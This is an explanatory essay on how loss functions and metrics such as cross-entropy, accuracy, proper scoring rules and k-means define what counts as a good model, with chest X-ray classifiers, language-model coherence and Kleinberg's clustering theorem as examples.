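# How loss functions set a single standard in machine learning, and what accuracy leaves out

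## Loss functions, metrics and standards of evaluation

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The program, called a model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To set the parameters, a training procedure needs a measure of how well the model is doing, which is almost always a single number. A loss function calculates this number by comparing a prediction with the true outcome, and lower is better. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) describes 43 widely used loss functions for tasks including classification, ranking and generating new data.

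Researchers then usually judge the finished model by another single number, such as accuracy, the share of cases it answers correctly. People who use the model often want other things too. A doctor may want to know how far to trust an answer, why the model gave it, or whether the model fails more often for some patients than for others. How much of this a single score can capture depends a good deal on its design.

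Chest X-rays are a convenient example because researchers have trained so many models on them. One is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability that it shows pneumonia.

### Training by one number

Here $x$ is an X-ray, $y$ is its label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. CheXNet's loss is a version of cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the X-ray shows pneumonia, the cross-entropy is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1.

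What engineers would like to make small is the expected loss, or risk, which is the average over all the cases the model may meet:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\,]$$

Nobody can compute this, since it covers patients who have not yet walked into the hospital. So engineers take the average over the $n$ training examples they have, and look for the parameters that make that average smallest:

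$$\hat{\theta} \in \arg\min_\theta \hat{R}(\theta), \qquad \hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this average as a proxy for the risk, which is the expected loss over the population, and calls the difference between the two the generalisation gap. Theory can put limits on the gap if the training examples are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) describes this assumption as the basis of the classical approach. Without some such link between the training examples and the population, a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on new cases.

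Gradient descent is the usual way to search for the parameters. From some starting point, the computer calculates the gradient of the average loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla \hat{R}(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size, and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. CheXNet used 16 X-rays at a time.

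Gradient-based training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and accuracy does not. Suppose a classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever its probability passes 0.5. If a small change to one parameter raises the probability for a patient with pneumonia from 0.40 to 0.41, the classifier has improved, but its answer and its accuracy stay the same. The gradient of the classification error is therefore zero almost everywhere, as Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*, so engineers train on a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy.

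Ordinary gradient descent also needs a single loss, because each loss has its own gradient and a step that lowers one loss may raise another. Quinton and Rey (2024) write in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* that the common remedy is to merge the objectives into one scalar loss, at the risk of making some of them worse. Their own algorithm keeps the objectives separate and looks for a step that makes none of them worse. It still needs a rule for combining the gradients into one step, because a model has only one set of parameters.

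### Loss, metric, benchmark and purpose

Accounts of a model's success often fail to distinguish between the loss used to train it, the metric its makers report, the benchmark on which they compute that metric, and the model's intended purpose. In machine learning on chest X-rays, each of these four has differed from the others.

CheXNet's training loss was a weighted cross-entropy that gave more weight to X-rays with pneumonia than to those without. The headline result used a different measure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged X-rays that have the disease) and recall (the share of diseased X-rays that the model flags). On 420 test images, CheXNet scored 0.435 and four radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of the four scored 0.442. There was no independent ground truth, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader, human or machine, by agreement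 with the other four. A radiologist's score therefore depended in part on agreeing with CheXNet.

For a second version of the network, which detects 14 diseases, they reported AUROC instead. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for pneumonia was 0.768. The claim that CheXNet reads pneumonia better than radiologists do is based on F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for medical researchers, rates both F1 and plain accuracy "inadvisable" because, at the thresholds that matter in a clinic, a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. It recommends AUROC.

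Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define a benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. A model's score estimates its expected loss under that metric, and the estimate is sound only if the evaluation data are independent of the model, numerous enough, and drawn from a single fixed population. Any broader claim, such as "this model can diagnose pneumonia", needs extra assumptions and evidence for them. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen X-rays for tuberculosis, reports that one model, CheXficient, had an AUROC of 0.969 on the Montgomery X-ray collection but 0.795 on TBX11K. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained pneumonia-detection networks on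 X-rays from three American sources and found that they performed significantly worse on images from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also identify which hospital system an image came from and adjusted their predictions accordingly, which presumably helps only with hospitals represented in the training data.

Rajpurkar and colleagues hoped to bring expert-level reading to places short of radiologists, but a test-set score cannot establish that a tool helps patients. The best evidence on this question comes from a trial of a different tool for a different disease. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in England with 93,326 X-rays. Software moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue on some days and left the queue alone on others. The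 median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days with or without the software. The time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference chance could easily explain. The software did cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays...*, a summary from the London hospital trust that led the trial. The delays lay in scan appointments, clinic slots and meetings, which image-reading metrics do not cover.

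### Three choices inside an objective

Anyone who writes a training objective has to decide what the model predicts, how much to penalize each kind of error, and how to add up the penalties over cases.

The target is what a model is trained to predict. CheXNet's developers labelled a training image positive if automatic software had extracted "pneumonia" from the radiologist's written report. Strictly speaking, the network therefore learned to predict a word in a report, which would not match the patient's condition if the radiologist was mistaken or the software misread the text. In nineteenth-century astronomy, as Campolo (2025) recounts in *Loss*, an error was the distance between an astronomer's measurements and an unknown true value, such as the position of a star. In machine learning, it is the distance between the model's output and an answer that somebody has supplied in advance.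 Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network in 1958, later wrote of the "desired" response. Campolo sees in that word a shift from uncertainty about a fact towards a norm. The X-ray labels support this reading because they record what the developers decided the machine should output.

Abraham Wald brought the term "loss" into statistics in 1939, with industrial production in mind, where a firm can state the importance of an error in money. In medicine, somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters. CheXNet's loss weights the pneumonia cases by the share of images without pneumonia, and the healthy cases by the share with it. If one image in a hundred is positive, the same predicted probability for the right answer therefore adds 99 times as much to the loss for a sick patient's X-ray as for a healthy one's. That ratio comes from counting images, not from anyone's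 view of the harm. The 14-disease version drops the weights. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that building a classifier of this kind means minimising the risks that its errors carry in its intended uses. If so, using a ratio taken from the dataset is also a judgement about those risks, even if nobody has examined it.

Even if doctors agree that a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, putting that weight in the training loss can give worse results than applying it afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained some X-ray networks with 99-to-1 weights in the loss, and others without weights whose predictions they adjusted after training. When both were scored by the weighted loss, the adjusted networks did better in all five runs, with an average loss of 0.749 against 0.805. Their explanation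 is that heavy weights shrink the differences from which a network learns. Under 99-to-1 weights, the best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% chance. Telling the two apart hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to improve the distinction. On final yes-or-no decisions the advantage was smaller, and for two of the four diseases they tried it disappeared. Still, the experiment shows that deciding how bad each error is doesn't settle whether to apply the weights during training or afterwards.

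Losses come in dozens of forms, but *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) calls the mean the "single de facto standard" for summarising them over cases. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on each of 100 patients, while another has a loss of 0 on 90 of them and 2.0 on the other ten. Both means are 0.2, so empirical risk minimisation does not favour either model, even if the ten patients all belong to one ethnic group. Holland and Tanabe find no reason in principle, only convenience and precedent, to use the mean alone; a median or a measure of spread would also be legitimate. They list rare catastrophes and poor results for under-represented groups among the things a good average can hide.

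### One criterion and several

However engineers settle these choices, they end up with a scalar criterion, a single number that ranks all models, apart from ties. With several numbers, it may be impossible to rank some models against each other. Quinton and Rey use the standard rule for comparing lists of scores, under which one model beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The AUROC figures from the tuberculosis audit, all for the same style of prompt, illustrate the effect of this rule.

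| Model | Montgomery | Shenzhen | TBX11K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.795 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.800 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.742 |

BioMedCLIP scores lower than the other two on all three collections, so it ranks below both. The rule does not rank those two against each other, since MedSigLIP leads on two collections and CheXficient on one. They make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no available alternative can improve on in one respect without being worse in another. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but this comparison takes the scores as given. CheXficient has the higher average score, 0.905 to 0.894, while MedSigLIP wins on more collections. Averaging is a form of scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number, and the data do not determine how to combine them.

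All three columns measure the same sort of thing, but standards of different kinds are harder to compare. A normative criterion is any standard by which people ought to judge a model, and accuracy is only one of them. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, returns to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of criteria for scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely accurate. Its loss function mostly measures geometric closeness to known structures and has no term that rewards understanding how a protein folds. Boge does not find this very troubling, because the researchers knowingly neglected understanding and the predictions are valuable in themselves. It is more worrying when the objective misses what the researchers wanted and nobody notices.

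Besides accuracy, five criteria come up repeatedly in arguments about machine learning. The first is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence should be true. A related criterion is abstention, the option of declining to answer. Fairness concerns who bears the errors, whatever their total. Interpretability is whether a person can follow how the model arrived at its output. Coherence requires a model's answers to be consistent with each other. If it puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, it cannot put the chance of "pneumonia or a collapsed lung" at 20%. The fifth criterion is obedience to rules that nobody wrote into the objective because everybody took them for granted. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Boge quotes, warn of trouble when an objective "fails to capture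 background societal norms about acceptable behavior".

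## Supervised learning: what each loss counts as a good prediction

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a recorded answer. When the answer is uncertain, the choice of loss determines which output is best. Suppose five patients at a clinic waited 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 minutes, and the clinic wants to post a single number as its prediction for the next patient. Zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong answer, however wrong, and 0 for a right one. Absolute loss is the size of the error in minutes, and squared loss is the square of that size. These are the average losses over the five patients:

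| Prediction | Zero-one loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 | 3.0 | 29.8 |
| 2 minutes | 0.8 | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| 4 minutes | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The best prediction is 1 minute under zero-one loss, 2 under absolute loss and 4 under squared loss, even though nobody waited 4 minutes. The clinic already knows all five times, so the predictions differ because each loss penalizes errors differently, not because data is missing.

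### Means, medians and quantiles

Zero-one loss picks out the most common value, or mode, because that is the answer most often exactly right. For squared loss, the expected loss of a prediction $x$ for an uncertain outcome $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The variance does not depend on $x$, so the best prediction is the mean. At the clinic the variance is 20.8, and a prediction of 2 adds $(2-4)^2 = 4$, which gives the 24.8 in the table.

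Under absolute loss, raising the prediction by a tiny amount increases the error by that amount for every outcome below the prediction and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. The total error therefore falls as long as more outcomes lie above the prediction than below it, and it stops falling at the median. How far the longest wait lies above the median makes no difference. If the patient who waited 13 minutes had waited 130, the median would still be 2, while the mean would rise to 27.4.

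The quantile loss tilts this balance by charging different rates for guessing too low and too high:

$$\ell_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y > x\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y \le x\end{cases}$$

By the same reasoning, the best prediction is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value with a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes below it. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half the absolute loss, so the best prediction is again the median. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the loss for each minute too low is three times the loss for each minute too high, and the clinic should post 3 minutes. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it is nine times as large, and the clinic should post 13 minutes.

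One compromise is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a chosen threshold and linear beyond it. Ciampiconi and colleagues describe it as less sensitive to outliers than squared loss. The best prediction for the clinic is 2.25 minutes with a threshold of 2 minutes, and 3 minutes with a threshold of 5.

The same is true of models that take inputs. Given enough data and flexibility, a network that predicts waits from the hour and the day will output the mean wait for each hour and day if engineers train it on squared loss, and the median if they train it on absolute loss.

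People who compare forecasts often overlook that squared error favors forecasting the mean, while absolute error favors the median. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast its true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Under squared error the statistician won easily, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. Under absolute error the pessimist came out slightly ahead, 0.96 to 0.97, because the distribution is so lopsided that its median is less than half the mean the statistician forecast. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86.

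The absolute percentage error divides the error by the true value. In three surveys of business forecasters that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. In the simulation, a constant forecast of 0.0000000001 scored 1.00, far better than the true mean, which scored about 258,000. The asset's value is sometimes tiny, and dividing by it gives any sensible forecast a huge percentage error, whereas a forecast close to zero is never off by more than 100%.

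Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring function in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and using a scoring function that is consistent for it. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity if reporting that quantity gives the lowest expected score. Some quantities have no strictly consistent scoring function. These include conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of the average loss in the worst cases, and, according to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), the sum of two different quantiles. A model cannot learn such quantities directly by minimising the average of a loss on single predictions.

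### Choosing a class and stating a probability

For a classifier, which chooses among categories, the average zero-one loss is one minus the accuracy. Predicting the most probable class minimizes the expected loss, no matter how probable that class is. Suppose two models predict pneumonia, one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99. If the patient has pneumonia, both predictions count as equally correct under accuracy, but their log losses (also called cross-entropy) are 0.67 and 0.01. If the patient is healthy, both count as equally wrong, but their log losses are 0.71 and 4.61.

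Accuracy and log loss can rank models in opposite orders. A model that is right on nine cases out of ten, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999, has an average log loss of 0.69 because its one mistake adds 6.91 to the total. It would get about the same log loss by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. A model that is right on only eight cases out of ten, but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8, has a better average log loss of 0.50.

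Engineers train on log loss or something like it even when accuracy is what they want, because accuracy gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The standard justification for such a substitute, or surrogate loss, is Fisher consistency. Ciampiconi and colleagues explain that minimising a Fisher-consistent surrogate over the true distribution of the data also minimises the expected zero-one loss. Log loss is Fisher consistent because the best output under it is the true probability of each class, which is enough to pick the more likely class.

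The hinge loss, used to train classifiers called support vector machines, is also Fisher consistent, so in the ideal case it leads to the most accurate classifier, as log loss does. But only log loss also trains the model to estimate probabilities. For the hinge loss, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model outputs a score $f$, and the loss is $\max(0, 1-yf)$. If the probability of the positive class is $p$, the expected loss for any score between $-1$ and $1$ is $1 + f(1-2p)$. The best score is therefore $f = 1$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so a patient with a 51% chance of pneumonia gets the same score as a patient with a 99% chance.

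The guarantee holds only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the minimum. Otherwise, a lower surrogate loss can come with lower accuracy, as in the ten-case example above.

Researchers mostly go back to accuracy when they report results. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers at each used it. Log loss and the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, each appeared in fewer than 15%. Flores and colleagues note that accuracy is simple and has long been the default. It is also easier to explain than log loss. But choosing the final model by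 accuracy ignores much of what the model learned from training on log loss, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Some writers reserve "strictly proper" for rules under which any other stated probability gives a higher expected penalty, which is the property that matters here.

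The Brier score for a single event is $(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $x^2$ if it does not, where $x$ is the stated probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability $p$. The expected penalty for stating $x$ is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the term $p(1-p)$, and $(x-p)^2$ is zero only when $x = p$, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has probability 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.65 raises it to 0.2425.

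Absolute error fails the test. The honest answer of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, but answering 0.65 lowers it to 0.47. The penalty keeps falling as the answer rises, reaching 0.40 at 1. As before, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise is 1.

Log loss is also proper. Its expected value, $-p\ln x-(1-p)\ln(1-x)$, has zero slope only at $x=p$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the use of proper rules for both judging forecasts and fitting models. The mathematics applies even if a model has no beliefs or motives. If the training loss is proper, the model with the lowest expected loss is the one whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies for each input.

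Flores and colleagues connect these rules to decisions. Accuracy is measured at a single decision threshold, 0.5, and counts both kinds of error as equally bad. The Brier score amounts to averaging the harm from the resulting decisions over every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Log loss also averages over these thresholds, but with more weight near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. So someone who doesn't yet know how users will act on a model's probabilities has a reason to prefer a proper rule.

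### How accuracy can require coherence

Honest probabilities are already more than most people mean by accuracy. A stronger argument that a good accuracy measure brings other standards with it comes from philosophy. The dominance theorem connects coherence to closeness to the truth, though the two seem like separate virtues because someone can be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything.

Suppose someone has a credence (a degree of confidence) of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its negation. The total Brier penalty is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, whether the claim is true or false. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.50 either way. The incoherent pair is less accurate whether or not the claim is true, so anyone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to give it up, even without learning anything about the claim.

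The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The ideal point is $(1,0)$ if the claim is true and $(0,1)$ if it is false. Coherent pairs, which add up to 1, form the straight line between these two corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the corner that matches the truth. The perpendicular from $(0.6, 0.6)$ meets the line at $(0.5, 0.5)$, which by Pythagoras is closer to both corners. Moving there reduces the penalty by the squared length of the perpendicular, $0.1^2+0.1^2 = 0.02$.

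The statistician Bruno de Finetti began this line of argument with the squared penalty, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used it to defend the laws of probability as norms for belief. Predd and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of events and any continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the penalties, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case. No coherent set has such an alternative. Their proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence, under which moving a forecast to the nearest coherent point still brings it closer to the points representing each possible case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the argument to rules that do not simply add penalties.

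The theorem also applies to the incoherent diagnosis that gives a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 20% chance of "pneumonia or a collapsed lung". Changing both figures to 25% lowers the total Brier penalty from 1.13 to 1.125 if the patient has pneumonia, from 0.73 to 0.625 if the patient has only a collapsed lung, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if the patient has neither.

Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, sees Joyce's argument as a plausible explanation of why consistency is worth having. For machine learning, the theorem means that a developer who scores related answers together under a proper rule does not need a separate term for coherence, because improving the score as far as possible will remove the contradictions.

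The argument depends heavily on the scoring rule being proper. Under absolute error, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total penalty of exactly 1 whatever happens, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the coherent pair. Joyce's later defence of strict propriety, from 2009, is roughly that if a measure of accuracy is not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent credences will expect some other credences to do at least as well, and could switch to them without new evidence. But for any coherent credences, some possible body of evidence makes them the only rational response, so the measure must be faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes Alan Hájek's criticism of this argument and Richard Pettigrew's defence of it. The premise about evidence already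 favours coherent credences, so a sceptic about coherence could reasonably reject it.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different objection, about evidence. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credence is 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The obvious correction is to lower your credence in tails to 0.3. But the corrected pair does not dominate the original, because its penalty is much larger if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). The coherent pairs that do dominate all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, below the 0.7 that the evidence supports. So dominance shows that the original pair is flawed without identifying the right correction. Joyce and Pettigrew have replied that accuracy can also support norms about evidence, and Meacham raises doubts about whether it can support both those norms and coherence.

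The total penalty also depends on which claims are included. Someone who drops the negation and keeps only a credence of 0.5 in the claim lowers their penalty from 0.50 to 0.25 just by having fewer opinions. Averaging the penalties instead rewards adding trivial truths, which carry no penalty when held with certainty. Jennifer Carr began investigating this problem in 2015, and Pettigrew later proved that no way of comparing different sets of claims meets all the conditions one would like. Benchmark designers face a practical version of this problem, since their choice of questions also affects the score.

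### Contradictions that a test set does not penalise

In ordinary supervised learning, the expected loss averages the losses on single inputs without comparing the model's answers to related inputs. For example, a claim and its negation are separate inputs, so if the test set contains only one of them, the model's answer to the other doesn't affect its test score.

Even the best possible model for a given dataset may contradict itself. Suppose the people who write a test favour true statements, so that 60% of its positive statements and 60% of its negated ones are true. A model with no other information gets the lowest Brier score by answering 0.6 to every statement, and it is perfectly calibrated on this test. But it gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, when the two probabilities should add up to 1. The contradiction would disappear if the test included every claim in both forms,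 because exactly one of each pair would be true and the two frequencies would add up to 1.

Under accuracy, a consistent model does not dominate an inconsistent one, even when each claim is paired with its negation. A model that answers "yes" to both gets exactly one right, while a consistent model gets both right or both wrong. The consistent model will do better on average if it is right more often than chance, but it does worse on any pair it gets wrong.

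True answers never contradict each other, so a model that gets closer to the truth has less room for inconsistency. Some evidence suggests that pursuing accuracy does reduce inconsistency in practice, though it doesn't eliminate it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Paleka and colleagues, who asked language models to forecast logically related events and found that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Chandak and colleagues then trained models on the outcomes of forecasts, without targeting consistency, and the models' scores on the same consistency checks improved. But even models that reasoned at length before answering had substantial violations in Paleka's tests.

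### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is proper, so training favours probabilities that match how the text actually continues. People write many things that are false or contradict each other. The probabilities of all possible next tokens after a given prompt add up to 1 by construction, but no such constraint links the probability of "yes" after a question to the probability of "yes" after its negation.

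In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude that coherence norms do not apply to a purely pre-trained model. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective just because it is false, unlike a false imagined scene. The internal states of such a model are correct to the extent that they help to predict text. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be correct only insofar as it helped with prediction. Contradictory text may call for contradictory predictions, and a model meets this standard by making them.

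Further training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, being true can become part of the function of the model's states, which makes those states beliefs. Joyce's accuracy argument then applies to them as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues concede the link is imperfect, because raters reward what they believe to be true.

To apply the argument they need a number for the model's credence. They ask whether a claim $p$ is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and divide by the total for agreeing or disagreeing:

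$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}$$

If the model puts 0.45 on "yes", 0.15 on "no" and the rest on evasions, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The definition deliberately does not require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1, so that a model can fail the test. It captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would give wrong credences for a model able to lie.

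Failures are harder to interpret. A model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is trained to two standards, so an inconsistent answer might come from meeting the first or violating the second. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on artificial text with a known degree of incoherence. In an early experiment, the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence in its data. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms are effective, though one would expect the same result from a model that simply copies its data. Tan and colleagues, cited by Andrews, reject the whole approach, disputing that theories of rational choice are a suitable basis for judging language models.

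Andrews sets aside whether models have beliefs and proposes a test of their stated probabilities that needs no correct answers. It uses another theorem of de Finetti's, which says that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, at prices implied by the probabilities, that makes whoever accepts those prices lose money in every possible case. The tester writes a set of events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for the probability of each, and has a computer find the most profitable Dutch book for a fixed total stake. If the model gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.6 each, the bettor puts half the stake against each and makes a sure profit of 0.1 per unit staked. If it gives them 0.5 each, the best sure profit is zero.

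This test is appealing because it is complete. If the sure profit is zero, no other check of the same answers can find a violation of the laws of probability. Developers could also use the profit as a penalty in training, which would compare answers with one another, as ordinary expected loss does not. Andrews is clear that the test can only supplement other measures, since a model that gives 0.9 to a false claim and 0.1 to its negation passes with a perfect score.

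A related method for reading credences from a model's internal states runs into the same limit. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, discuss a technique by Burns and colleagues that fits a simple function to those states by minimising

$$(q + q' - 1)^2 + \min(q, q')^2$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the estimated credences in a claim and its negation. The first term penalises incoherence. On its own, it would be satisfied by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes one of the two credences towards zero. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and so do answers of 0.1 and 0.9.

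## Unsupervised learning: choosing a criterion when there are no labels

In unsupervised learning, the training examples have no recorded answers, so engineers cannot score a model by how often it is right and must decide what counts as a good result. For clustering, which sorts examples into groups, sensible standards can contradict each other. Density estimation, which models how probable each possible example is, has a more settled standard, and developers use that standard to train large language models.

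### Clustering

The best-known clustering method, k-means, divides the data into $k$ clusters so as to minimise the total squared distance between each point and the mean of its cluster:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is its mean. Another method, single linkage, starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest points are closest together, until $k$ clusters remain. This makes the smallest gap between clusters as large as possible.

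Suppose five patients waited 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 minutes, and a clinic wants to sort them into two groups:

| Split | k-means total | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3, 5, 7, 10 | 26.75 | 2 |
| 1, 3 / 5, 7, 10 | 14.67 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5 / 7, 10 | 12.50 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 / 10 | 20.00 | 3 |

The best split under k-means is between 5 and 7 minutes, while single linkage puts the 10-minute patient in a group alone. The five numbers alone don't determine which split is correct. A clinic that wants to describe a typical short wait and a typical long one would prefer the first, and a clinic looking for unusual cases would prefer the second.

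Even the choice of units can change which clusters k-means finds. Suppose four patients are aged 30 or 60 and waited 10 or 70 minutes, one for each combination, and k-means sorts them into two clusters by minimizing the total squared distance to the cluster centers. If the clinic records waits in minutes, grouping patients by wait gives a total of 900 and grouping them by age gives 3,600, so k-means groups them by wait. If the clinic records waits in hours, grouping by wait still gives 900 but grouping by age gives 1, so k-means groups them by age. With labels, the engineers could check which version predicts better on new patients.

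The objective also doesn't help in choosing the number of clusters, because adding clusters never raises the lowest possible total. For the five waiting times, that total falls from 48.8 with one cluster to 12.5 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 0 with five, when every patient is a separate cluster.

### Kleinberg's theorem

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg asked whether any clustering rule could satisfy three conditions that all seem reasonable. A clustering rule here takes the distances between points and divides the points into clusters. Scale-invariance requires the clusters to stay the same when all distances are multiplied by the same positive number, as when converting metres to feet. Richness requires that every possible division of the points be the result for some set of distances. Consistency requires the clusters to stay the same when distances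 within clusters shrink or stay the same and distances between points in different clusters grow or stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no rule for two or more points meets all three conditions. If one did, then by richness some set of distances $d$ would make it put every point in its own cluster, and another set $d'$ would make it put all the points together. Multiplying $d'$ by a large enough number makes every distance exceed the corresponding distance in $d$. By scale-invariance, the rule must still put all the points together. But going from $d$ to these larger distances only moves separate clusters further apart, so by consistency the rule must also keep every point in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

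Single linkage can satisfy any two of the conditions, depending on when it stops merging. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it fails only richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, such as two metres, it fails only scale-invariance. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it fails only consistency. K-means with a fixed $k$ fails richness, and Kleinberg showed that it also fails consistency.

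So one reply to the theorem is to give up whichever condition matters least for the job. An epidemiologist linking people who sat within two metres of each other needs a rule that distinguishes two metres from two kilometres, while someone who needs exactly four delivery zones does not need richness.

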